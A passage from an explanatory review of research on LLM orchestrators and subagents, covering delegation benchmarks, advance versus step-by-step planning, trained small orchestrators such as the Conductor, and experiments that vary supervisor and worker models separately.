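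Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' own delegation plans, which removed most of its mistakes about when and to whom to delegate. It then succeeded about as often as the same model working alone. On the tasks it solved, their figures imply that it took about 13% fewer steps, counting only the slowest branch of parallel work, and cost roughly 3.2 times as much. So on these tasks, good allocation made the model somewhat faster but no more accurate. The annotators designed their plans to run work in parallel and keep contexts short, and a plan designed to catch errors might have done better.

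Kimi-K3 did best by delegating selectively. It called subagents on only 57 tasks and did not delegate half of the tasks that annotators had marked for delegation, yet it was the only model whose success rate, speed and cost all improved. Across the whole benchmark, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task with subagents available and succeeded less often. The two models differed greatly in judging when they could do a task alone.

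A comparison of individual runs suggests caution about crediting the gains to delegation. Across eight models, Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which the version that could use subagents did better than the single agent in some respect, but in 305 of them the main agent hadn't used any. In 124 cases the single agent succeeded and the version with subagents failed, and more than half of those failures began with a subagent's error that the main agent didn't stop. The main agent accepted bad work on tasks it could have done itself, so being able to do a task evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will check others' work on it.

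### Planning ahead and planning step by step

AOrchestra's orchestrator decides what to do next after each result, and Anthropic's lead agent does so after each batch of results. An orchestrator can also write the whole plan in advance and then take no further part. *AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares planning in advance with deciding step by step on 650 business procedures, each with several sets of inputs and conditions, for 3,220 runs in all. A procedure might read support requests from one program, open tickets in another and alert the right team. The workers are software tools, so the study isolates the timing of decisions from the difficulty of dealing with other agents.

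In the advance condition, a model writes a complete workflow, including loops and branches for foreseeable cases, before it sees any actual input. The workflow then runs without the model. In the step-by-step condition, the model sees the input, calls one tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. Liu and colleagues score each run by how closely it follows the correct sequence of actions and whether it makes the right changes, such as opening one ticket and not two. The reason to plan in advance is to reduce model use: for the three models they compare on this measure, working step by step took 23.2 times as many model calls and 3.64 times as much generated text.

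Every model was more accurate when it worked step by step than when it planned in advance. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50.78% step by step and 10.11% with advance plans, a gap of 40.67 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the gap was 8.53 points, and its advance plans scored 59.88%. Liu and colleagues describe the difference between these gaps as a 79% reduction, but the trend is uneven. GLM-5.2, another 2026 model, had a gap of 42.93 points, slightly wider than its predecessor's.

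Much of the gap came from plans that couldn't run at all, because they gave a tool the wrong kind of argument or referred to a result that an earlier step would not produce. GLM-5.2's plans failed to give a scorable run 61% of the time, against about 0.1% when it worked step by step. Failed runs count as zero, so its 19.23% for advance plans works out as

19.23 / (1 − 0.6134) ≈ 49.7%

on the runs that could be scored, compared with about 62% step by step. On those runs the gap shrinks from 43 points to about 12, although the plans that ran may have been the ones for easier procedures.

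Seeing the actual input before planning hardly changed the average accuracy of six models, so they had not been failing for lack of that information. When models built the plan piece by piece and a program checked the form of each piece as they added it, accuracy rose by an average of 9.98 points, even though nothing had yet run. Part of the apparent benefit of reacting to events therefore comes from learning of a mistake before building on it. Letting models see their finished plans run and then revise them added about 6 points, nearly as much on new inputs as on those they had practised with. Training on 3,000 other procedures added 12.18 points on average.

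A supervisor needs to know more about the work to plan it in advance than to direct it step by step. A model that works step by step can call a tool, look at the result and adapt. To plan in advance, it must already know what input each tool takes and what it returns, and it must foresee every outcome that would require a different next step. If each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of producing an outcome the plan doesn't cover, the plan will cover all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

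If a company runs a procedure a thousand times, acquiring that knowledge once and putting it into the plan can be worth the effort. The trailer company needs its report on Portugal only once. If the first search shows that a rival already sells the same trailer there at half the price, the legal check may no longer be worth doing, and only an orchestrator that decides after seeing the result can drop it. Advance planning also did poorly in MS-Eval. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to consult a planning agent before starting, it delegated needlessly on 61.0% of the simpler tasks and, on the tasks it delegated and solved, took nearly 40% more steps than the same model working alone.

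### The case for an orchestrator without domain knowledge

Some builders want the orchestrator to know as little as possible about the work. Salesforce's *How to Set Up a Super Agent with Connected Subagents* advises customers to limit the supervisor's instructions to routing (matching each request to a subagent) and to keep domain knowledge in the subagents. This is meant to make the system easier to maintain. When one agent holds the instructions for billing, deliveries and promotions, the instructions interfere with one another, the agent makes odd choices, and nobody can tell where a fault lies. If each subject has its own agent, a team can test and repair it separately.

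*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a system at the mining company Eramet that applies the same principle. When a dispatcher asks, for example, why performance dropped last week, the orchestrator passes the question to one agent that analyses equipment and another that analyses the trucks' work cycles. Each agent has its own data tools, a file of specialist knowledge and the company's written procedures. The orchestrator, which "carries no domain analytics of its own", reads a description of each agent, chooses which to ask and combines the answers. Engineers can add an agent for maintenance or energy without rebuilding the orchestrator.

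Neither account includes much testing. Guerin and colleagues report four queries, which cost between $0.28 and $0.42 and took between 70 and 130 seconds, and say that this is not an evaluation. Salesforce estimates that routing by description alone worked about 80% of the time in one build, a delivery company's assistant with three subagents.

In one kind of failure among the remaining fifth, a customer who has waited too long for a delivery demands a refund, and the supervisor sends the request to billing because it contains the word "refund". If the order is still on its way, the request belongs with logistics. The builder corrected this by having the supervisor look up the order's status and adding a rule that sends every request about an order in progress to logistics. The rule is only one line long and takes no skill in logistics or accounting, but it is knowledge of the delivery business,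 and a person who understood the business had to supply it.

Salesforce tells builders that the supervisor "shouldn't be making decisions", but also makes it responsible for privacy rules, clarifying questions to customers and deciding when to call in a person. A supervisor that asks a customer to clarify "I need help with my account" has to know what kinds of account problems there are.

The mining orchestrator has no special files or tools, but it runs on a stronger model (Claude Sonnet) than the two agents it consults (Claude Haiku). It may well know more about mining than they do, apart from what is in their files, and it has to use that knowledge. In an example that Guerin and colleagues made up to illustrate the system, each agent supplies its own suspected cause for a drop in performance. The orchestrator then attributes the drop to an unplanned mechanical stoppage and mentions lost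 time in queues. A broken shovel can itself make trucks queue, so to decide whether there are two problems or one, the orchestrator has to understand how the parts of a mine affect each other.

AOrchestra also puts specialist knowledge in its orchestrator's prompts. The prompt for software repairs includes instructions to check whether the subagent found the faulty code, changed it appropriately and ran the tests. The prompt for terminal work includes instructions to check unusual cases, such as what happens when a user interrupts the program. An experienced programmer would ask the same questions about someone else's work. The orchestrator can ask them without being able to write the repair, but the prompt supplied them.

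Success criteria are the hardest part of a brief to write without knowing the work. In the museum task, the first brief defined a visible hand as one with fingers or the structure of a hand, and excluded paws and hooves, although the museum question contains no such definition. Six turns later, the orchestrator treated its own definition as part of the question and sent a subagent to check whether the monkey, the dog and the pig had hands or paws. This did not affect the answer, but if the carver had given the pig trotters, following the orchestrator's definition could have produced a wrong answer to the question.

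Some criteria apply to any subject, such as requiring the date of each source and a list of points the subagent could not settle, but others are specific to one subject, such as whether the legal memo covers trailers for children. The best argument that an orchestrator doesn't need expertise is that it can learn the specific criteria by first asking the legal subagent which facts about a trailer determine the rules that apply. This takes one more delegation and depends on the subagent giving a complete answer. The orchestrator must also be able to choose its next steps as it learns more. In the museum task, AOrchestra needed two rounds to learn which figures the question meant, and a plan fixed after its first guess would have sent every subagent to the wrong works.

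## A small model that directs larger ones: the Conductor

The Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Japanese company Sakana AI, learned by trial and error, whereas AOrchestra's small orchestrator learned by copying a stronger model's decisions. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) had it write plans for much larger models to carry out, and rewarded the plans that led to right answers. Its seven workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models, one of which, Qwen3-32B, counted as two because it worked both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Even the smallest worker is nearly four times the Conductor's size.

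### A plan in three lists

The Conductor plans the work for other models instead of answering questions itself. It writes a short explanation and then three lists, each with one entry per step, for at most five steps. One list identifies the worker for each step by number, another gives the briefs, and the third, the access list, sets which earlier results each worker will see. Software runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's output to the user.

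One example is a problem that asks for a program to count the "complete" subarrays of an array. An array is an ordered list of values, and a subarray is an unbroken stretch of it. A subarray is complete if it contains as many different values as the whole array. For example, the array [1, 2, 2] has two complete subarrays: [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The Conductor's plan for this problem had two steps.

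| Step | Worker | Brief | Earlier results the worker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Develop an efficient way to count the complete subarrays | None |
| 2 | 0 | Write it as a Python program | All |

The access list also lets workers answer independently. The Conductor gave two workers the same medical question about intestinal muscle, let neither see the other's answer, and had a third check both. The checker therefore had two separately formed opinions, which Goldman's novice also needs before he can learn anything from agreement between experts.

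The briefs contain very little knowledge of the subject. "Develop an efficient algorithm" only repeats what the user wanted. For a much harder problem about the cheapest way to connect the points of a network, the Conductor used all five steps, telling the workers in turn to understand the problem, analyse the network, develop a strategy, write the program and test it. It didn't suggest what the strategy might be. In another plan for the subarray problem, it even asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the problem into subtasks and told the other two workers to follow Gemini's plan. Nielsen and colleagues call this "role abdication". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Conductor kept the formal authority and Gemini had the real authority.

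### Learning from right and wrong answers

The training set contained 960 problems with known answers, drawn from competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, general reasoning, and programming. In each of 200 rounds, the Conductor wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, and the workers carried them out. A plan scored 0 if the software couldn't read its lists, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right.

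The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each plan with the other plans for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the plan's own reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

Suppose four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like the one that worked and less likely to write plans like the unreadable one. If three of the four plans had been right and one wrong, the wrong plan would still have earned 0.5, but its advantage would have been −1.73, because the three right plans would have raised the average to 0.875.

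If every plan for a problem earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The reward also applies to the whole plan, so when a strong worker makes up for a bad brief, training reinforces the bad brief along with the good choice of worker. Only a large number of plans can average out such accidents. The Conductor wrote 51,200 plans over 200 rounds. At the trained model's average of three steps per plan, that would be around 150,000 calls to the workers.

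The Conductor's prompt identified the workers only by number, so that the model would try them all and not rely on their names. The prompt also contained four sample plans from earlier training runs, which may have given some clue to which workers go well together. Otherwise the Conductor had to learn each worker's strengths from the rewards. Early in training it wrote sensible instructions but rarely had work checked. By the end it was assigning planners, asking workers to show their reasoning so that others could use it, and having later workers check and refine earlier results. It also used more steps for programming problems than for factual questions, although no part of the reward depended on the number of steps.

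### The Conductor against its workers

Nielsen and colleagues compared the Conductor with each worker alone under two conditions. In the "full" condition, the workers could reason at length. In the "restricted" condition, also used in training, each worker could write at most 4,096 tokens and used as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Of the four benchmarks, AIME25 is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other two, including LiveCodeBench, test programming. The training set included problems from an older version of LiveCodeBench but none from the other three benchmarks.

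| Benchmark | Best worker, full | Conductor, full | Best worker, restricted | Conductor, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 46.67 | 66.67 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.8 | 87.5 | 75.25 | 81.31 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.90 | 83.93 | 57.50 | 64.29 |
| BigCodeBench | 37.51 | 37.86 | 35.8 | 37.8 |

With full reasoning, the gains are small. The 2.5-point gain on AIME25 is less than one of its 30 questions, although the researchers averaged over repeated runs. The gain is about five of 198 questions on GPQA Diamond and half a question on BigCodeBench. The best worker also varies by benchmark: GPT-5 leads on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench, and Gemini leads on GPQA Diamond and BigCodeBench. Across all seven benchmarks in the paper, the Conductor averaged 77.27, and GPT-5, the best single worker, averaged 74.78. Someone who already knew the scores could have averaged about 75.8 by using the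 best worker for each benchmark. Choosing one worker per benchmark could therefore have provided about 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5. The other 1.5 points required dividing problems or choosing workers question by question.

The Conductor's gains look far more impressive when the workers' reasoning is restricted, especially the 20 points on AIME25. Extra attempts alone don't explain these gains. When GPT-5 could revise its own answer up to five times, its average on four other benchmarks rose only from 63.72 to 64.52, while the Conductor averaged 72.35. But the AIME25 gain fell to 2.5 points once the workers could reason at length. Much of what the Conductor added there seems to have been planning and checking that strong workers can do themselves when they have enough room to reason. If so, this kind of supervisor will have less to add as workers improve.

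The Conductor also did better than earlier systems for combining models. Mixture-of-Agents, which sends each question to several models and has another merge their answers, averaged 62.13 on the same four benchmarks and cost about 4.9 cents a question, against 2.4 cents for the Conductor. On LiveCodeBench it did worse than GPT-5 alone because wrong answers from weaker models caused errors in the merged answers. MasRouter, which assigns models to roles that people designed, cost only 1.3 cents a question but averaged 56.89.

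### Choosing workers and writing briefs

One experiment helps separate the value of choosing workers from that of writing briefs. Every step went to GPT-5, so the Conductor could still divide the problem and write the briefs but could not choose workers. On AIME25, GPQA Diamond and BigCodeBench, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.62, the Conductor with only GPT-5 averaged 69.81, and the full Conductor averaged 72.89. Of the 4.27-point gain, about 1.2 points came from dividing and briefing and about 3.1 from using different workers. On AIME25, where GPT-5 was already the best worker, having a choice made no difference.

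In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor to choose workers and access lists but replaced every brief with an instruction to solve the user's question. Under restricted conditions, its scores on mathematics, exam questions and general reasoning each fell by less than one point, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 64.29 to 58.62. Programming problems have many requirements for the program's form and behaviour, so there is more for a brief to specify.

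A Conductor with 3 billion parameters, trained in the same way, ended up choosing the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions it wrote for the workers. In one example, a user asked for a final result without explanation. The 3B model passed that request, which was meant only for the final answer, to the first worker. That worker left out its reasoning, so the next worker had no reasoning to check.

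In the most surprising comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the Conductor's place without being trained for the role. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench and averages over the four benchmarks in the previous table, all with full reasoning.

| Who directs | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (GPT-5 works alone) | 82.90 | 72.19 |
| GPT-5, with all seven workers | 50.86 | 59.95 |
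| GPT-5, with the three strongest workers | 67.43 | 70.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the three strongest workers | 70.29 | 71.59 |
| Conductor, with all seven workers | 83.93 | 75.65 |

GPT-5 did worse as a supervisor than it did alone, even though it could have assigned every step to itself. With seven workers to choose from, it sometimes gave the last check to a small open model that broke the required answer format. GPT-5's average rose by 10 points when the researchers removed the open models, but this relied on people knowing which workers to leave out.

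The result doesn't show that a 7B model is a better manager than GPT-5. Nielsen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's weaker performance to mistaken beliefs about other models, such as not recognising that Claude was weaker on LiveCodeBench. But they also say GPT-5 received the same prompt as the Conductor, which lists workers only by number. If GPT-5 saw only numbers, it couldn't have known which worker was Claude, and the experiment compares a supervisor that has seen its workers' results with one that hasn't. On either reading, GPT-5's great skill at the work didn't give it the knowledge it lacked about the workers.

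Some of that knowledge is very specific. On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor did best when Gemini and Claude planned and GPT-5 wrote the final program, and much worse when GPT-5 planned. On one BigCodeBench problem, GPT-5 kept adding unwanted details to a chart's title, and a final check by the much smaller Qwen3-32B fixed it. An expert programmer would have no reason to know either fact before trying these arrangements.

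### What the Conductor does not judge

In its basic version, the Conductor writes the whole plan before any worker starts, so it never judges a result and can't reject an answer, ask for another attempt or stop early. If the plan includes a check, a worker performs it. If the last worker is wrong, the user gets the wrong answer. In the formula for accepted results, the Conductor raises p, the worker's chance of being right, while a and b depend entirely on the workers that do the checking.

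Planning ahead seems to do less harm here than in AgentOrch's business procedures, where the workers were software tools that needed exact inputs and planning ahead greatly reduced accuracy. The Conductor's workers are language models that can interpret a loose brief and adapt to what the previous worker produced, so a plan of three vague steps can still work after a surprise that would break a precise one. The questions, such as geometry problems, are also self-contained, so nothing found partway through will change what is being asked.

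Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version of the Conductor that reads the final answer, then returns it or writes a new plan. Under restricted conditions, this raised the average score on three unfamiliar benchmarks from 61.93 to 63.00. The largest gain was on BigCodeBench, where the score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 as the Conductor's revised plans moved work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini. This version still delegated much of the judging to its workers. In one recorded case, it called a program apparently correct, then assigned one worker to review it and another to verify it.

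The BigCodeBench results also show that knowledge of which worker to use can transfer poorly. The Conductor had learned in training that GPT-5 was good at programming, which was true of the training problems but much less so of these. Its knowledge of particular workers will also go out of date. After the researchers briefly retrained it with random subsets of the seven workers, it could use the open models well when no others were available. This retraining prepares it for a missing worker, but not for an eighth worker whose number it has never seen.

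### Related systems and newer workers

The Conductor's workers are all models from 2025. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SciOrch*, tested a similar idea with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 240 science questions, many of which involve figures from real research. Their orchestrator, which has 8 billion parameters, sends one part of the question to one of 16 commercial models, reads the reply, and then delegates again or submits an answer.

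The 8B model answered 27.52% of the questions correctly on its own. As a trained orchestrator, it averaged 55.17% over five runs, compared with 52.92% for Gemini-3-Pro, the best single model. The advantage over Gemini is small, and orchestration cost more. In the run that Guo and colleagues report in detail, which scored 56.66%, the 240 questions cost $10.42, compared with $5.97 for Gemini alone. The test questions also came from the same two collections as the training questions.

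The 8B model's training results are more informative. Guo and colleagues also used the 176 questions that taught it to delegate to train it to answer directly, and two standard methods raised its score to only 31.24% and 28.10%. As an orchestrator, the model scored 40.0% before any training and about 55% after learning to delegate. So 176 questions were far too few to make the small model good at science but enough to make it noticeably better at delegating scientific questions, which is good evidence that knowing how to allocate work can be separate from being able to do it.

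SciOrch's results also give an idea of how much a supervisor loses when it can't judge its workers' answers. For 74% of the questions in one of the two collections, at least one of Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o gave the right answer. A supervisor that always recognised a right answer could have scored 74% with those three models alone. SciOrch had 16 models available and scored 49.30% on its test questions from that collection. Some of the 74% may be lucky guesses, but the gap is wide, and Guo and colleagues say that their orchestrator does not check the facts in its workers' replies.

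*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), slightly older than the Conductor, includes cost in the reward. It trains an 8B orchestrator that can use web search, run code, and consult specialised or general models, seeing each result before its next step. Only right answers earn a reward, which is larger if the answer is cheap and fast and uses the tools the user prefers, weighted by how much the user cares about each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the orchestrator scored 37.1% against 35.1% for GPT-5 and was 2.5 times as efficient. On a test of using software tools to serve customers, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps and still did better than an agent that used GPT-5 throughout.

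Su and colleagues found different biases in models that had no training for the role. GPT-5 sent most of its work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, while the small Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. Su and colleagues also gave the orchestrator a description of each model it could consult, so that it could start using a new model without further training. To produce each description, they collected the model's attempts at ten tasks, noted which had succeeded, and had another language model describe its abilities.

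In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the orchestrator even more of this knowledge in advance. Its prompt ranks the workers by ability and by cost, and the researchers acknowledge assuming that these rankings are accurate and stable. The orchestrator still has to learn when the stronger worker is worth its price. During training, the weaker worker's share of the calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics benchmark and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks.

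E3-Orch sets one intermediate goal at a time, plans the steps towards it, and reads the results before setting the next. When Liu, Luo and colleagues made it plan the whole task at once, its average scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 in research questions, where the drop was more than a quarter of the original score. An orchestrator with 7 billion parameters also beat one with 3 billion on every reported benchmark, including the mathematics set (90.4 to 85.4) and GAIA (20.5 to 15.2).

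The larger model is probably better at dividing tasks, writing briefs, reading results and doing the work itself, so this comparison can't show which of those skills mattered. The briefs may have mattered, because the two sizes of Conductor chose the same workers but differed in their briefs. Some forms of the job also seem to require a minimum model size. Guo and colleagues tried a 4B orchestrator, and it failed to produce valid ways of dividing the questions.

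### Work without an answer key

All these orchestrators learned from tasks with known answers. Sometimes a language model graded their work, but it did so by comparing the work with a reference answer or a required result. Few such tasks exist for work that involves many steps and tools, so Su and colleagues had language models invent them. A model made up a database for a business, the tools for using it, a customer's request and the correct sequence of actions. A program could then check whether the orchestrator had left the database in the right state.

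They discarded any task that language models failed to solve in eight attempts. Guo and colleagues similarly kept questions from one of their collections only if at least one of five leading models had answered correctly. Both choices make sense, because when every worker gets a question wrong, all plans earn the same reward and the orchestrator learns nothing. But the orchestrators then get no practice in recognising tasks that none of their workers can do, where the right decision would be to stop or escalate to a person.

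A report on selling bicycle trailers in Portugal has no answer key. An orchestrator trained on mathematics and programming may not choose well between two legal agents, since the Conductor's trouble with BigCodeBench suggests that even one kind of programming can be a poor guide to another. The company could instead pay for grading. If one legal agent gets 80% of its memos right and the other 70%, even a perfect grader would need about 150 memos from each before the difference was twice its standard error, and therefore unlikely to be luck. A firm that wants one report will never have that many memos, although a company that sells legal agents to thousands of firms might.

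A language model would cost less as a grader but would make mistakes. If it accepted 84% of correct memos and 34% of wrong ones, the same rates as the mathematics checker in *Checking the Checkers*, it would pass 74% of the better agent's memos and 69% of the weaker agent's. That gap is half the true difference between the agents, and detecting it would take about 650 memos from each.

More memos won't help if the grader's mistakes favour one agent. Suppose the weaker agent writes so convincingly that the grader accepts 70% of its wrong memos. It then passes about 80% of that agent's work,

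0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80

against 74% for the better agent. An orchestrator trained on these grades would learn to prefer the worse lawyer, and more training would only make the preference stronger.

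## Experiments that change the supervisor and the workers separately

AOrchestra replaced a strong orchestrator with a weak one and kept the subagent the same. The result shows how much performance drops with a weaker supervisor, but not whether it would drop more with a weaker worker. To find out which role needs the more capable model, researchers have to change each one separately. Studies from 2026 have done this with small general-purpose models and with agents that run buildings, and another study has compared supervisors that cannot process visual or audio input.

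### A reasoning orchestrator with small workers

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams from the Qwen3 family of open models. The orchestrator had 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the subagents had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. One subagent searched the web, another wrote and ran Python programs, and a third read attached files. The subagents could not communicate with each other, and only the orchestrator could read the system's short record of each completed step. The researchers could also turn reasoning on or off separately for the orchestrator and the subagents. With reasoning on, a model writes out its working before it acts.

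The table gives the 8B orchestrator's results on GAIA's 165 validation questions, the same set AOrchestra used when it swapped orchestrators. The subagents ran with their own reasoning turned off.

| Size of subagents | Orchestrator without reasoning | Orchestrator with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.9% (13 questions) | 23.0% (38) |
| 8B | 12.7% (21) | 23.0% (38) |
| 32B | 13.3% (22) | 23.6% (39) |

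When the orchestrator reasoned, using subagents 19 times as large produced one more correct answer. Turning on the orchestrator's reasoning produced 17 to 25 more. Chance could easily shift any of these scores by five or six questions, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit from larger subagents, but chance is a poor explanation for a gain of 17. Turning on reasoning in the 8B subagents instead of the orchestrator produced only five more correct answers. It also added about six seconds to the average question, while the orchestrator's reasoning added less than one second because it led to fewer delegations.

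Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters more than the subagents', but their figures support a narrower claim. They describe the gain from a 32B orchestrator as moderate, and in at least one pairing there was a loss. With 8B subagents and reasoning on for every model, the 8B orchestrator solved 41 questions and the 32B one solved 35. The 32B model does better at math and science when each model works alone, so greater skill at the work did not reliably make it a better supervisor. The large gains came from turning on the orchestrator's reasoning, which does not add to its knowledge.

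When the 8B orchestrator reasoned, it scored higher but did almost all of the work itself. Its score on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 20.0% to 55.0%, and its calls to subagents fell to zero. On GPQA's 198 science questions, its score rose from 42.4% to 58.6%, and its calls fell from 72 to 5. Because it delegated so little, these gains are not evidence about supervision.

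On GAIA the orchestrator still needed its subagents. It solved 38 questions with all three subagents, but only 22 without the web searcher and 27 without the file reader. It seems to have needed their access to the web and to files more than their judgement. In each delegation, the subagent received a short brief and replied once, whereas AOrchestra's subagents could work for up to 50 steps. When the 8B model was given the same tools directly, with no subagents or shared record, it solved 36 questions with reasoning on. Delegation therefore added two correct answers, which could be due to chance.

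Some of the subagents did little, as in one GAIA question that asks which type of shop in a mall has the lowest ratio of revenue to rent. An attached file lists the shops with their revenue and rent. The file reader returned this table correctly whether or not the orchestrator reasoned. Without reasoning, the orchestrator could not interpret the table and gave no answer. With reasoning, it planned the calculation before asking for the file, then worked out the answer from the table.

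Another question comes closer to showing a use for expertise. The orchestrator had to identify the type of model that two customer retention studies, one by a researcher named Fader, have in common. Without reasoning, it sent out a general query, got back an overview of the field and picked the wrong type. With reasoning, it recalled that Fader is known for probabilistic models of how long customers stay, put the researchers' names and the subject into the query, and found the answer with one search. Knowing a little about the field led to a better brief here, but the same kind of knowledge did harm in another case, where the orchestrator was so sure of one fact that it worded the search to confirm it and missed the answer.

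Knowing the answer did not always help the orchestrator judge a report, either. In some cases the 8B model gave the right answer from memory when it had no tools, but abandoned it when a search returned something wrong or nothing. When the model ran without reasoning, having subagents lowered its GPQA score from 44.9% to 42.4%, a difference of about five questions.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether a supervisor of capable workers needs expertise. Its subagents were little more than tools, so the orchestrator had to do the reasoning. A fairer test would let the subagents work for many steps, so that a larger model could perform better in that role. It would also use stronger models, since the best Qwen3 system solved only a quarter of the GAIA questions, while AOrchestra with Gemini-3-Flash in both roles solved 80%.

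### Specialists that depart from the plan

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) tested many more pairings in a specialised field, building operation. Its orchestrator directs 11 specialist agents, which have 72 tools between them for changing and running a simulation of buildings with their heating and cooling, solar panels and batteries. The study tried each of five models as the orchestrator with each of the five as the specialists, giving 25 pairings. The strongest model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the others were open models with 30, 9, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each pairing handled 53 test requests under three ways of dividing decisions between orchestrator and specialists, for a total of 3,975 runs.

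Accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. With GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, accuracy could exceed 90% across the range of specialists, while better specialists improved it little when the orchestrator was weak. Jiang and colleagues explain that a specialist can't make up for being given the wrong subtask or for steps put in the wrong order. They advise builders with a limited budget to spend it on the orchestrator first.

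The study's accuracy measure partly guarantees the finding that the orchestrator matters most, because it mostly scores the orchestrator's decisions. Each request came with an expected plan, and the score averaged how closely a run matched that plan on the specialists called, the tools used, the order of the steps and the settings given to each tool. The orchestrator always decides which specialists to call and in what order. In two of the three arrangements it also names the tools and fills in the settings, leaving the specialist to carry out written instructions.

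The three arrangements differed in how much the orchestrator knew about its workers' tools. In the first, it read full descriptions of every agent and tool and wrote a detailed plan in one go. In the second, it chose agents and tools by name, then read the full descriptions of only the chosen tools and completed the plan. In the third, it set goals and left the specialists to choose tools and settings. Averaged over all the pairings, the systems used 22% of the expected tools in the first, 69% in the second and 64% in the third. Reading everything at once overwhelmed most of the models, though not GPT-4o-mini. An orchestrator that knew only what each specialist was for did nearly as well as one that looked up the details it needed, and it called the right specialists slightly more often (75% against 72%).

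Model size was a poor measure of ability in these tests. The 4B model produced fewer perfect runs than the 1.7B model (46.2% against 50.9%). The 30B model sometimes did worse than the 9B model, partly because it ran out of time on the researchers' computers.

In the 2,650 runs where the orchestrator had specified tools and settings, the specialists followed its plan 82.7% of the time. They followed it in 86.6% of runs when the specialist was smaller than the orchestrator, and about 8% less often when it was larger. Average accuracy was 52.5% when specialists followed the plan. Jiang and colleagues report a 26.2% drop when specialists departed from it, and infer that a specialist's own reasoning usually does harm.

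That inference is doubtful for two reasons. A specialist can only be larger than its orchestrator if the orchestrator is one of the smaller models, whose plans are more often wrong. Some departures may therefore have been reactions to bad plans, and those runs would have scored badly anyway. The scoring also counts against one kind of departure. For tools, it is

accuracy = expected tools that the run used / all expected tools

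If the expected plan has three tools and a specialist skips the third because the second already returned the answer, the score falls to two-thirds, even though the user loses nothing. A specialist that uses all three and adds an unnecessary fourth still scores 100%. Dropping a tool can never raise this score, and in 59% of all departures from the plan, the specialist only dropped tools.

Accuracy was 9.9% higher when specialists departed from the plan in one way, keeping the planned tools but changing the settings. The evidence is weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 22 such comparisons and the researchers made several. Still, a specialist would probably know details such as the exact setting for a cooling unit better than a planner would.

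The specialists in this study had few other ways to know more than the orchestrator. Each was a general-purpose model with a short description of its role and a list of permitted tools, but no special training or private files. The orchestrator had read descriptions of the same tools. A specialist's departure from the plan was therefore mostly a second opinion from a model with no better information. This reasoning doesn't apply when the specialist knows something that the orchestrator doesn't.

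Suppose 80 of a supervisor's 100 plans are right. A specialist that follows all of them gets 80 right results. A second specialist departs from 20 plans without knowing which are bad, so it abandons 16 right plans and 4 wrong ones. If half of its replacements work, it gets 64 + 10 = 74 right results. A third specialist also departs from 20 plans, but it knows the subject, so it abandons only 5 right plans and 15 wrong ones. If 80% of its replacements work, it gets 75 + 16 = 91. The second and third specialists depart equally often, but only the third does better than the one that follows every plan, so a supervisor can't decide whether to forbid departures just by looking at how often they happen.

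The researchers' demonstration shows what a knowledgeable specialist could add. A building manager asked how costs and comfort would change with a more efficient cooling system and a larger battery. The orchestrator ran the right simulations, and the building's simulated daily energy cost rose by 19.5% because the battery charged on a fixed schedule, which made the building buy more electricity from the grid. An engineer who knew about the schedule could have predicted this and suggested an extra simulation with different controls. A score based on an expected plan would give no credit for that suggestion.

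The bicycle-trailer company could face the same problem. Its orchestrator might tell the legal subagent to check the rules for luggage trailers, and the subagent might then see in the catalogue that the trailer also carries children. If the subagent followed the plan anyway, it would write an accurate memo on the wrong rules. The orchestrator should have the subagent report the conflict before continuing, so that the orchestrator can decide what to do next. To decide, it would need to understand why the difference matters, which takes much less legal knowledge than spotting the problem.

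### Work that the supervisor cannot see or hear

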